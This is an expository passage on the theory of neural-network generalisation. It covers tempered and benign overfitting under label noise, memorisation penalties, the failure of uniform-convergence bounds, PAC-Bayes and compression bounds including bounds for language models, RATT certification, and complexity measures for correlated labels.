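Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove that some deep networks behave like a nearest-neighbour classifier. The networks' weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1. A fixed "teacher" network produces the true labels, and random flips change a share p of them. The result covers two networks that fit every training label: the one with the fewest weights, and one drawn at random from all weight settings that fit. In both cases, the error on noisy labels approaches 2p(1 − p), which is 32% for p = 0.2 and corresponds to an error of p on clean labels.

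Counting bits explains this result. Listing which of the n labels are wrong takes about n·H(p) bits, where H is the entropy function from the bound on stored label noise. For p = 0.2, this is 0.72 bits per label. Harel and colleagues construct an interpolating network from a copy of the teacher plus little more than n·H(p) one-bit weights. The smallest interpolating network is no larger, and it has to use almost all of its bits to record the flipped labels, which leaves almost none to record which inputs were in the training set. If nothing about the network distinguishes training inputs from new ones, it must disagree with the teacher equally often on both. That rate is p, because the network reproduces every flip in the training set.

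If the flips depend on the inputs, the proof gives only an upper bound of 1 − 2^(−H(p)) on the error, about 39% for p = 0.2. The theorem also requires at least 16 layers, hidden layers wider than about n^(3/4) for the randomly drawn network, and many more examples than the square of the input dimension. It does not cover gradient descent, which may select an atypical network. The measured slope of one is still evidence that trained networks make similar errors.

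### Where the wrong predictions fall

Memorised label noise can affect some kinds of new image much more than others, which average error does not show. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and relabelled 30% of the cats as objects, which made only 3% of all training labels wrong. They then trained a residual network to zero training error on these two labels, so it was never told which images were cats. On new images, the network classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, while its classification of other animals was largely unaffected.

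Another experiment used a more complicated pattern of label noise. Training images in each class kept their label with probability 50% and were relabelled as one of two other classes with probabilities of 20% and 30%. The network's predictions on test images from each class followed nearly the same proportions. Decision trees and kernel methods behaved similarly.

Nakkiran and Bansal conjecture that, for any grouping of the inputs that the same kind of model could learn from the same number of examples, an interpolating classifier predicts labels within each group in about the same proportions as in training. A perceptron trained on mislabelled cats also made errors on other inputs, because it cannot reliably distinguish cats from dogs even when trained on correct labels. Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture for the nearest-neighbour classifier under the mild condition that the neighbours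 of random test points are distributed like random points. If 30% of training cats are labelled "object" and a new cat's nearest neighbour is nearly always a cat, the classifier labels about 30% of new cats "object".

They also trained pairs of classifiers on separate sets and found that the two agreed about as often as either agreed with the test labels. In the nearest-neighbour example with p = 0.2, two such classifiers are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of photographs. This is also each classifier's accuracy on noisy labels.

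Ensembles, in which many models vote, are an exception. Each model behaves as if it picked a label at random in the proportions found in the training data, so the vote usually returns the most common label. Voting therefore removes much of the noise, as it does with several neighbours. Networks stopped early do not reproduce the full noise pattern either, but their errors on test images still resemble those on training images. At every stage of training, the network reproduced about as much of the noise on new images as it had fitted.

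### One model for a rule and its exceptions

Some exceptions to a rule are worth memorising. English speakers form most past tenses by a rule, but they must also remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* analyses a task that requires both learning a rule and memorising facts. Each input is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows the rule, which is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of these numbers. Otherwise, the label is a fair coin flip, which must be memorised as a fact. On average, half of the facts agree with the rule, so the labels have the same distribution as if each rule label had been flipped with probability ε/2.

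The researchers score the model on the randomly labelled training examples and on new inputs labelled by the rule. A linear model can't do well on both, because weights that match the rule do not reproduce the random labels.

A kernel method can. In high dimensions, two independent inputs are almost perpendicular, so their similarity ρ is close to 0, while an input's similarity to itself is 1. For a kernel K(ρ), only two numbers then matter:

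μ₁² = K′(0) and μ⋆² = K(1) − K(0) − K′(0)

Apart from a constant, the kernel matrix is approximately μ₁² times the matrix of similarities ρ plus μ⋆² times the identity matrix. The μ₁ part is a linear function of the inputs, which can fit the rule. The μ⋆ part acts like an extra feature unique to each training example, so the model can store that example's label with almost no effect on its output for other inputs.

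The balance between the two parts determines how the model divides its capacity. If μ⋆ is too large, the private features also absorb the labels that follow the rule, and the linear part learns less from them. If it is too small, the linear part has to bend to fit the exceptions. For squared loss with a ridge penalty λ, the error on the rule is lowest when

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² · ( π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1 )

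provided that this gives a λ of at least zero. The main result follows from setting λ to zero: a kernel with exactly the right ratio stores every fact and also learns the rule as well as any kernel can under this loss. For ε = 0.1, this requires μ⋆² to be 0.94 times μ₁². With 2.2 examples per input dimension, the error on the rule is then 20.8%, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. With hinge loss, which ignores examples that the model classifies correctly by a sufficient margin, no kernel achieves both optima exactly.

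With more examples per dimension, the error on the rule tends to zero even though the model stores all the facts, so the overfitting is benign. This is consistent with the tempered results because they hold the dimension fixed. Here the dimension grows with the sample, so the inputs stay nearly perpendicular and each example keeps its private feature. With or without a ridge penalty, the kernel method needs four times as much data to halve its error, whereas the best possible method needs twice as much, so storing the facts is not the only obstacle to faster learning.

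In a test on CIFAR-10, 1,228 of the 6,144 training images were automobiles with random labels, while the labels of cats and dogs followed the rule. After training a convolutional network, the researchers froze its features and refitted the output layer with different ridge penalties. With features from an untrained network, the model failed to reproduce many of the automobile labels at the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs. With features from a trained four-layer network, it reproduced all of them. This test is easier than the theoretical task because the exceptions were all automobiles, whereas in the theory they are scattered among inputs that follow the rule.

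### Penalising memorisation

Becker and colleagues tested the effect of reducing memorisation in a network. Their random label prediction head is the extra output layer that learned about 70% of the random labels on ImageNet. They used 100,000 different random labels for about 1.28 million images, so guessing would be right once in 100,000 tries. On CIFAR-100, they also trained whole networks of different widths on random labels. Their accuracy rose and fell with the head's, which supports using the head as a proxy for Rademacher complexity when comparing networks.

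To reduce memorisation, Becker and colleagues added a penalty that rises steeply when the head predicting the random labels assigns high probability to the correct one. The penalty changes only the network's features, while the head is still trained to predict the labels. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points. Using ten heads, each with a different set of random labels, raised it further, to 69.2%. The same penalty gave no improvement when they reshuffled the random labels every epoch, so that there was nothing to memorise. They also trained a new head on the features of a penalised network, and it recovered only about 15% of the labels. The penalty had therefore removed most of the information about the random labels from the final features.

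Much of the memorisation had moved to earlier layers. Becker and colleagues attached a head to each of the network's 12 blocks and penalised only the last. Accuracy on the random labels fell in the last three blocks but rose in blocks 2 to 6. When they penalised all 12 blocks, measured memorisation fell in all of them, but test accuracy did not improve. Reduced memorisation therefore does not fully explain the gain on ImageNet, which may depend on where in the network the features specific to single images remain available.

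### Is memorisation useful for rare examples?

On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to sampling. When there are enough images of a class, the features they share reflect the class itself, so a network does better by relying on them. When there are too few, the shared features may be coincidental, and a new image may resemble one training image more than the class as a whole. Memorising that training image's label then helps.

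Vitaly Feldman published a similar account in 2019. He counts a label as memorised if a model predicts it correctly only when that example is in the training set. Natural data have a long tail of unusual cases, many of which appear only once in training. A model that memorises the label of the only photograph of a rare dog breed can also recognise the next photograph of that breed, which it could not do if it had ignored the first as an outlier.

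Several results fit both explanations. A transformer also lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the difference was not due to the architecture. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when the subset was large, even though networks memorised more of the smaller subsets. On a version of ImageNet with some classes made rare, networks trained with the penalty failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images. However, that experiment used a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for the full ImageNet and did not compare it with other regularisation methods. Any strong restriction may reduce accuracy on rare classes first.

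Part of the loss on CIFAR-100 occurs because the test set contains near-copies of training images, for which a memorised label is usually correct. The penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset in which new images replaced the copies.

Comparing individual images gives less support for the link with Feldman's account. Feldman and Zhang had scored each CIFAR-100 training image by how much training on it improved the prediction of its own label. These scores had a correlation of only 0.08 with how often the head predicted the image's random label, although the head's accuracy on each image was stable across repeated experiments. Becker and colleagues explain that two similar photographs of a rare object get low Feldman scores, because each helps to predict the other, even if the network memorises both. The head therefore does not single out the images that are worth memorising according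 to Feldman's account. A more direct test would be to penalise memorisation only for images with high Feldman scores.

The evidence is clearer for wrong labels. Becker and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of ImageNet's training images. The penalty reduced the network's fit to those images, left its fit to the correctly labelled ones high, and raised test accuracy.

### Flipping labels anew at every step

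Label noise can also prevent memorisation if it changes during training. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, start with correct labels and flip a new, small random share of them at each gradient step. In their theoretical model, each input has one patch containing a signal shared by all examples of its class and another containing random numbers specific to that example. A network can fit the correct labels using either patch, and it memorises when it uses the random one.

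If the signal is weak, ordinary gradient descent mostly memorises. Huang and colleagues prove that its training loss becomes arbitrarily small while its test error stays at 24% or more. With new label flips at every step, the training loss stays above a fixed level, but the test error is close to zero if the input dimension is much larger than the square of the number of examples.

The flips affect the two patches differently because only the signal patch is shared across examples. The weights that memorise an example depend almost entirely on that example's own label. Each time the label flips, the update pushes these weights back, and the push is stronger the more confident the network has become, so memorisation levels off. The signal weights combine updates from all examples, most of which have the correct label at any given step, so they continue to grow.

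In a simulation with 200 examples, 2,000 input dimensions and 10% label flips, test accuracy rose steadily while the training loss fluctuated around 0.5. Ordinary gradient descent reduced the loss almost to zero but generalised poorly. The simulation had far fewer dimensions than the theorem requires, so the effect may hold beyond the conditions of the proof, which covers only one kind of two-layer network. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 also benefited, and the advantage grew as Huang and colleagues added more noise to the images.

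A fixed wrong label pushes the weights in the same direction every time the example appears, so the network can lower its loss by memorising the error. A new flip is usually gone at the next step, so memorising it does not help lower the loss, and over many steps the correct label has more influence. This holds only while flips are rare. In Yu and Guth's experiments, the photographs received entirely new random labels after every epoch, so the labels did not revert to the correct ones.

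## Whether complexity bounds can explain large networks

The Rademacher bound is informative only for classes that fit random signs badly, but large networks fit them almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2016 that such bounds cannot explain why these networks generalise. Later work showed that some narrower bounds fail too. Others give informative numbers, usually for a modified version of the trained network.

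### The argument from random labels

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, report an experiment with two classes that makes the argument easy to check. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 600 units to tell the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. With true labels on 55,000 images, its training error was 0.1% and its test error 1.8%. With random labels on the same images, it reached a training error of 0.7%, which is a correlation of 1 − 2 · 0.007 = 0.986 with the random signs. The class therefore has an empirical Rademacher complexity close to 1. For δ = 0.05, the bound on the test error of the network trained on true labels is

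0.001 + 0.986 + 0.017 = 1.004

The theorem is correct, but the bound is vacuous.

The network trained on random labels had a test error of 50.8%, so its generalisation gap was about 50 percentage points, and any valid bound on the gap must be at least that large. A bound that depends only on the function class, the inputs and the sample size has the same value for true labels, so even a better proof could not make it guarantee a lower error than guessing.

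This also rules out explanations based on VC dimension. Dziugaite and Roy note that on MNIST, 72 hidden units in the first layer are enough to make VC bounds vacuous. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to uniform stability, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change a model's loss. Uniform stability is a property of the training algorithm alone, so it is the same for true and random labels.

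The argument does not apply to bounds that depend on which function training selects. Norms and margins differ between networks trained on true labels and those trained on random labels, as they should, but a useful bound must also be small. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the best Rademacher bounds of this kind on networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and found the bounds vacuous.

### Bounds that grow with the data

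Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds can also grow with the sample size while the test error falls. They trained networks of depth five, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell with the sample size n as n^(−0.43), while the product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Two margin bounds, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data makes the test error 2.7 times smaller and the bounds at least 4.8 times larger.

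These networks were trained on one example at a time. The bounds improved with larger batches, so their growth is not inevitable. That growth led Nagarajan and Kolter to ask whether the problem was these particular norms or uniform convergence itself.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

The main example is a linear classifier whose inputs have two parts. The first part, x₁, reveals the label y (+1 or −1) because it equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part, x₂, consists of D independent normal random numbers unrelated to the label, where D is much larger than n. Their squares add up to about 32.

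The weights start at zero, and training adds yᵢxᵢ for each example. After n examples, the weights on the two parts are

w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ

The classifier's output is ⟨w₁, x₁⟩ + ⟨w₂, x₂⟩. The first term is always 4y, which has the correct sign. The second depends on the input:

| Input | First term | Second term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4y | near 0 | about 4y, correct |
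| Training example | 4y | about 32y | about 36y, correct |
| Training example with x₂ reversed | 4y | about −32y | about −28y, wrong |

For a new example, the second term has a standard deviation of 32·√(n/D). If D = 1,024n, the standard deviation is 1 and the test error is about 3 in 100,000. The training error is almost always zero. But the classifier misclassifies every example in S′, which is the training sample S with the sign of every x₂ reversed.

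To get the tightest possible uniform bound, Nagarajan and Kolter consider only the classifiers that training actually produces. They also exclude a share δ of all possible samples, which must be the same samples for every classifier. S′ is as probable as S because the normal distribution is symmetric, so the probability that S or S′ is excluded is at most 2δ. If δ is at most ¼, at least half of all samples S are kept together with their S′. For these samples, the bound must also hold for the classifier trained on S when it is evaluated on S′. Its error there is 100% although its test error is almost zero, so any uniform bound is close to 1.

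In this example, the error on the sample is far above the test error, which is the reverse of the usual gap. The argument therefore does not apply to a bound that limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but point out that existing techniques limit the difference in both directions. Rademacher complexity does so because reversing all the random signs leaves their distribution unchanged. The norm-ball bound also fails here, because the weight vector has length 6√n and the margin is about 36, which gives a bound of about 1.9 for every n.

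Setting w₂ to zero would produce an equally accurate classifier with very few weights, which is easy to certify. But certifying it would not explain why the original classifier generalises.

Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a network with 100,000 hidden units. Each class consisted of points on its own sphere in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a sample as probable as the original. The network misclassified every point in this new sample. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small distortions around the training points. These distortions hardly affect new examples, but they prevent uniform convergence bounds from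 explaining why the network generalises.

The proof covers the linear classifier and one kind of infinitely wide network, but the result for the spheres is experimental. All the examples use training without explicit regularisation, and Nagarajan and Kolter leave open whether weight decay would restore uniform convergence. The examples do not contradict the theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

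### Two repairs

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained model. If Q is the substitute and h the trained model, the gap of h is the sum of three differences:

[test error of h − test error of Q] + [test error of Q − training error of Q] + [training error of Q − training error of h]

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. A good substitute leaves out some details of the training set, which raises its training error but reduces its generalisation gap.

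In one of their examples, the inputs are strings of 40 bits, and the label depends on whether more than half the bits are 1. The learned classifier is wrong only on strings outside the training set that are the opposite of a training string, with every bit flipped. For 10,000 training strings, its test error is at most 1 in 100 million. But it mislabels almost every string in the sample made of all the opposites, so two-sided uniform convergence fails as before. The substitute discards the first k bits of every training string and redraws them at random for each prediction. It has the same expected test error as the original classifier, but it no longer reliably fails on the opposites. With k = 30, their theorem bounds the original classifier's expected gap by about 0.005 percentage points.

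They also treat linear regression with noisy labels, where the trained model is the shortest weight vector that fits every label. The substitute is the shortest weight vector that fits the labels with the noise removed. The class of such substitutes satisfies uniform convergence under known conditions for benign overfitting. Nobody can compute the substitute from real data, because that would require the noiseless labels. Uniform convergence is also only part of the explanation, because a separate argument must show that fitting the noise adds little test error.

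Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, keep the trained model but compare it only with functions that have zero training error on the same sample. This removes the troublesome cases, since a classifier that gets all of S′ wrong does not interpolate S′. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, they prove that every interpolating weight vector of length at most B satisfies

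test loss ≤ (1 + γ) · B² · E‖x‖² / n

provided that B is at least the length of the true weight vector w*. The correction γ shrinks as n grows. Apart from this correction, the right-hand side is approximately the square of the familiar norm-ball bound B·√(tr K)/n, because tr K is about n · E‖x‖².

If the noise in the labels has variance σ² and the inputs vary in many more than n directions, fitting every label takes a weight vector of length at most about ‖w*‖ + σ·√(n / E‖x‖²). Substituting this for B gives a test loss of at most about

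(σ + ‖w*‖·√(E‖x‖² / n))²

When the second term vanishes, the loss approaches σ², the lowest that any predictor can achieve. The full theorem makes the second term smaller by handling a few strongly varying directions separately. The constant in the bound has to be 1, because a constant of 2 would guarantee only 2σ². Earlier results for general distributions had large constants and logarithmic factors, so they could not establish benign overfitting.

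Koehler and colleagues show that a small norm can explain why a model generalises after fitting noise. Their bound covers every interpolator with a small enough norm, which is useful because training may not find the one with the smallest norm. They see no reason why the result should need normal distributions, but their proof assumes them. The proof also does not cover neural networks.

### Bounds that weight functions by a prior

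Another approach gives each function its own bound. Before seeing the data, one assigns every function h in a countable class a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the short proof. Hoeffding's inequality holds for each function with failure probability δ·P(h), and these probabilities add up to at most δ. The bound holds even if the prior doesn't describe how the data arose or how the network was trained, though a poor choice of prior makes the bound larger.

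One useful prior favours functions with short descriptions. If a model can be stored in C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. A network that fits into 1,000 bytes and was trained on 50,000 examples would have a gap of at most 24 percentage points at δ = 0.05, however many weights it had before compression. For a network that stores 50,000 random binary labels, at one bit each, the bound is at least 59 points. The bounds differ even though the class is the same, because each bound depends on the function that training selects.

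PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a probability distribution Q over functions. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q is from the prior P. If a network still works after large random changes to its weights, Q can be broad and the divergence small.

Dziugaite and Roy used a normal distribution centred on the network's initial weights as P. They started Q at the trained weights, then adjusted its centre and the spread of each weight to minimise the bound. The table shows the results for the network with 600 hidden units.

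| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training error, original network | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Test error, original network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error, random weights from Q | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error, random weights from Q | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on test error | 16.1% | vacuous (1.352) |

On true labels, the bounds for six networks were between 16.1% and 22.3%, even though the largest had 2.4 million weights. The bound on random labels is vacuous, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing general. Its value of 1.352 partly reflects imperfect optimisation. Ideal optimisation would have moved Q back towards P, with a training error near 50% and a divergence near zero.

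The 16.1% bound holds with probability 96.5% for a network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. It does not apply to the original fixed-weight network, and it is almost five times the measured test error. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds on the original classifier are nearly vacuous too in their linear example. They suggest that adding noise to a network or compressing it may lead to better bounds by suppressing the small distortions around training points.

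### Compressed networks and language models

Compression has since produced tighter bounds for image classifiers. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that, with at least 95% probability, bounds the CIFAR-10 test error of a model with millions of parameters at 16.6%. The bound applies to a network compressed into fewer dimensions, which Wilson says often performs nearly as well as the original.

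Bounds for language models usually apply to the average loss in predicting the next token. Tokens in a text depend on one another and the loss has no upper limit, so the simple formula does not apply directly. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues published informative bounds for language models, including some with billions of parameters.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, study models whose number of parameters grows in proportion to the amount of training data. Their bound on the generalisation gap depends on how much the loss varies. As the models grow, this variation falls, and so does the error from rounding the weights to fewer bits. The bound therefore becomes tighter with scale, even though the number of parameters per token stays the same.

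*Requential Coding* (2026) fixes the data at 2 billion tokens and varies only model size. Its bounds improve as the model grows, as does the true test loss. The previous best bounds, which were based on rounding the weights of trained models, were competitive only for small models trained on a lot of data. The new code describes a "student" model distilled from the original, so the bounds apply to the student.

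*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proves guarantees for training after pre-training, in which a model receives rewards for answers a program can check. The pre-trained model is already known, so only the change in its weights has to be compressed. The guarantee is about the reward and depends on the text the model generates, whereas the pre-training bounds concern prediction of existing text.

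*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of a prompt chosen by optimisation while the model's weights stay fixed. Even with fixed weights, there can be so many possible prompts that the bound is vacuous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and equal prior weight on all prompts of 20 tokens, ln(1/P) is 216, and the bound from 100 examples is above 1 at δ = 0.05. If a better prior reduced ln(1/P) to 60, the bound would fall to 0.56. The paper therefore uses more informative priors.

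These guarantees hold only for the distribution the training examples came from. For instance, a bound on next-token loss does not limit how often a model gives false answers to questions.

### Certifying a network with random labels

Random labels can also provide a guarantee on a trained network's error. In *RATT* ("randomly assign, train and track"), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) train a network on n correctly labelled examples mixed with m unlabelled examples that they label at random. If the network fits the clean examples but not the randomly labelled ones, it must have a low error on new, correctly labelled examples.

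For two classes, let e_C be the training error on the clean examples and e_R the training error on the randomly labelled ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ e_C + (1 − 2e_R) + (√2·e_R + 2 + m/(2n)) · √( ln(4/δ) / m )

The proof uses the half of the random labels that happen to be wrong. Apart from random fluctuations, a learner that minimises training error fits these wrong labels at least as well as wrong labels on new examples. With two classes, its error on new wrong labels is 1 minus its error on new correct labels, so the test error is at most 1 minus the training error on the wrong labels. This training error can be estimated without knowing which labels are wrong, because e_R is roughly the average of the errors on the correct and wrong halves, and the error on the correct half is close to e_C. The error on the wrong half is therefore about 2e_R − e_C, which gives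 the first two terms of the bound.

The term 1 − 2e_R is the trained classifier's correlation with the random labels, so it is never larger than the Rademacher complexity, apart from random fluctuations. For example, with a training error of 5% on 40,000 clean examples and 48% on 8,000 randomly labelled ones, the first two terms add up to 9%, and the last adds 6 points at δ = 0.1. If the network had fitted all the random labels, the bound would have been vacuous.

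Garg and colleagues prove the inequality for learners that find the lowest training error in their class. Under a mild stability condition, they also prove a slightly weaker version for linear models trained by gradient descent. For deep networks, they have to assume that the error on wrongly labelled training examples is no higher than on new examples with wrong labels, up to a small term. This assumption is plausible because training fits the network to those training examples. The bound held in all of their experiments.

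The training set had one randomly labelled example for every five clean ones. A BERT language model fine-tuned to classify film reviews had a guaranteed accuracy of 79.8% and a measured accuracy of 88.0%. The best model trained without random labels reached 92.5%. The next table shows accuracies in per cent for tasks with ten classes. The main terms use only the two training errors, and the full guarantee is a further 30.7 points lower because of the limited sample size.

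| Data and network | Main terms | Full guarantee | Measured | Trained on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, perceptron | 93.1 | 62.4 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| MNIST, ResNet | 96.8 | 66.1 | 98.8 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10, perceptron | 48.4 | 17.7 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 76.4 | 45.7 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The bounds' main terms follow the measured accuracy fairly closely, but the full guarantees are much weaker. With ten classes, each percentage point of random labels that the network fits raises the bound on its error by 10 percentage points.

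The method works because networks tend to learn the clean labels first, and it usually needs early stopping or weight decay to keep them from fitting the random ones. It certifies the network trained on the mixture, as it stood when training stopped. Using a set of labelled test examples would be simpler, and Garg and colleagues do not propose to replace that approach in general. Their method is useful when extra examples are available without labels. It does not explain why networks learn the clean labels first.

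### Did classical learning theory fail?

Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had found a precise formal measure by which these enormous networks are simple, and they repeated this view in 2021. Wilson disagrees, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." Both sides accept that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity of the whole class do not explain the results, so part of the dispute is about what counts as classical theory. These two measures dominated attempts to explain generalisation in 2016, and the random-label experiments showed that they could not explain it for large networks. Wilson points to PAC-Bayes and countable-class bounds, which also date from the last century and do distinguish true labels from random ones.

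Wilson also argues that the puzzling behaviour is not specific to neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise, but it fits simple data with a simple curve if training penalises higher powers more strongly. A Gaussian process, a kernel-based statistical model, perfectly fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still generalises reasonably well, as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. Wilson attributes this to a "soft inductive bias", meaning that the class contains very complicated functions but the method favours simpler ones when they fit equally well.

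This preference need not come from gradient descent. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew network weights at random until they found a set with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. Solutions that generalise may occupy much more of the weight space than those that don't. Larger networks also tend to be more compressible after training, though Wilson calls the reason an open question.

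The bounds are computed after training. They show that a network generalises because it fits the data and has a short description, but they do not explain why training on natural images or text produces such a network, which remains an open question. The bounds may be enough for someone who wants a guarantee, but predicting in advance which networks will generalise also requires an answer to that question.

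The bounds are also loose when networks fit noisy labels. Suppose 20% of binary labels are randomly flipped and a network fits them all. The network has to store at least 0.72 bits per label, so the bound based on its description length is at least √(0.72 · ln 2 / 2) = 0.50, however well one compresses it. The sharper form that Dziugaite and Roy use cannot go below 39%. Both values are well above the optimal error of 20%, and even above the nearest-neighbour classifier's 32%. Wilson counts benign overfitting among the phenomena that these bounds describe, but uses the term for any model that can fit noise and still generalises on structured data. The bounds are too loose to explain benign overfitting in the stricter sense, where a model's error approaches the optimum although it has fitted the noise. Koehler and colleagues' result explains this stricter sense, but only for linear regression.

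## How easily a model fits labels that are correlated with one another

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits independent random signs. To cover signs that depend on one another, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition*, define a more general quantity, the τ-complexity:

τ-complexity of H on S = E_τ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ τᵢh(xᵢ) ]

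The vector τ = (τ₁, …, τₙ) can have any probability distribution. Independent entries that are +1 or −1 with equal probability give the Rademacher complexity, and independent normal entries give a related measure called the Gaussian complexity.

Suppose that each label τᵢ is still +1 or −1 with probability one half, but the labels may now be correlated with one another. For classes with outputs of ±1, the τ-complexity is still 1 minus twice the average lowest training error on these labels. The correlation between two labels, E[τᵢτⱼ], is the probability that they agree minus the probability that they differ.

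### Correlated signs and a norm ball

For the linear functions in a norm ball of radius B, the earlier derivation of the complexity bound needs only one change. In the sum of Kᵢⱼ·E[τᵢτⱼ] over all pairs of inputs, the terms with i ≠ j no longer vanish. If Σ is the matrix of the correlations E[τᵢτⱼ], the sum equals tr(KΣ), so

τ-complexity ≤ B·√(tr(KΣ)) / n

The Σ in KΣ and K⁻¹Σ is this matrix, not a sum. Each pair of inputs contributes the similarity of the two inputs multiplied by the correlation between their signs.

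The shortest weight vector that fits labels y exactly has squared length yᵀK⁻¹y, as in the calculation for independent labels. The average of this squared length over labels with correlations Σ equals tr(K⁻¹Σ).

For the two photographs with similarity 0.8, the squared length was 5.56 − 4.44·y₁y₂. The average of y₁y₂ is now the correlation between the labels. The τ-complexity depends on the length of the signed sum of the feature vectors, which is 1.90 if the signs agree and 0.63 if they differ. The best function in the ball achieves a correlation of B/2 times this length, which is 0.95B in the first case and 0.32B in the second.

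| Label correlation | Chance that the labels agree | Average squared length to fit them | τ-complexity | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 2.00 | 0.89B | 0.91B |
| 0 | 50% | 5.56 | 0.63B | 0.71B |
| −0.8 | 10% | 9.11 | 0.38B | 0.42B |

Correlation between labels makes them easier to fit when similar inputs tend to have the same label, and harder when similar inputs tend to have opposite labels. If the feature vectors are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entries of K are zero and correlation makes no difference.

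The effect is larger in bigger groups. Suppose that in the earlier set of 1,000 photographs (ten of each of 100 animals), two photographs have similarity 0.8 if they show the same animal and 0 otherwise. With a separate coin flip for each photograph, the average squared length is about 4,500 and the bound on the τ-complexity is 0.032B. With one coin flip per animal, the length falls to 122 and the bound rises to 0.091B. If every animal instead gets five "cat" and five "dog" labels, the length is 5,000 and the bound is 0.014B.

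### When a high score is uninformative

One limiting case of the τ-complexity is a class that realises every labelling of the sample. It scores 1 whatever the distribution of the signs, because it can match any signs that come up. Its score is therefore the same for correlated labels as for independent ones. Large networks that fit random labels almost perfectly are close to this case.

The score also doesn't measure how a model fits the labels. If one coin flip per animal sets the label for all of that animal's photographs, a lookup table with one entry per photograph and a table with one entry per animal both fit the training set perfectly, but only the second helps label new photographs of the same animals.

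When the signs are perfectly correlated, a single coin flip sets all of them. Even the class of two constant functions then scores 1, because one of the constants always matches. A score of 1 on independent signs means that the class can fit pure noise, but here a high score no longer indicates overfitting, because the matching constant is also right on every new photograph whose label comes from the same coin flip.

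The two constants score 0.080 with one coin flip per animal, the same as with 100 independent signs, and 0.025 with 1,000 separate flips. Massart's lemma requires independent signs, but the flips are independent across animals, so it applies to the sums over each animal's photographs. The bound becomes √(2 ln N / 100) instead of √(2 ln N / 1,000), where N is the number of labellings the class produces.

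### Equal numbers of positive and negative signs

Signs can also be slightly negatively correlated. Suppose we deal n cards, half marked +1 and half marked −1, to n inputs in random order. If the first input gets +1, fewer +1 cards remain for the others, so any two signs have a correlation of −1/(n − 1). *Permutational Rademacher Complexity* (Tolstikhin, Zhivotovskiy and Blanchard, 2015) studies the complexity measure these signs give.

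On four points, the two constant labellings have a permutational complexity of 0, because half the signs always disagree with each of them. Their ordinary complexity is higher, at 0.375. For the class of all six labellings with two signs of each kind, the permutational complexity is the higher one, at 1, compared with an ordinary complexity of 0.625.

These differences shrink as the sample grows. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, Tolstikhin and colleagues prove that the two complexities differ by at most 1/√n on the scale used here, or 0.01 for 10,000 points. They also prove that the permutational complexity is at most about 0.8% larger than the ordinary one at that sample size.

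A tiny correlation between signs can still matter because it applies to every pair. If all n feature vectors have length 1 and similarity 0.8 to one another, the norm-ball bound is B/√n for independent signs but 0.45B/√n for balanced ones, because balanced signs cancel the component that all the vectors share.

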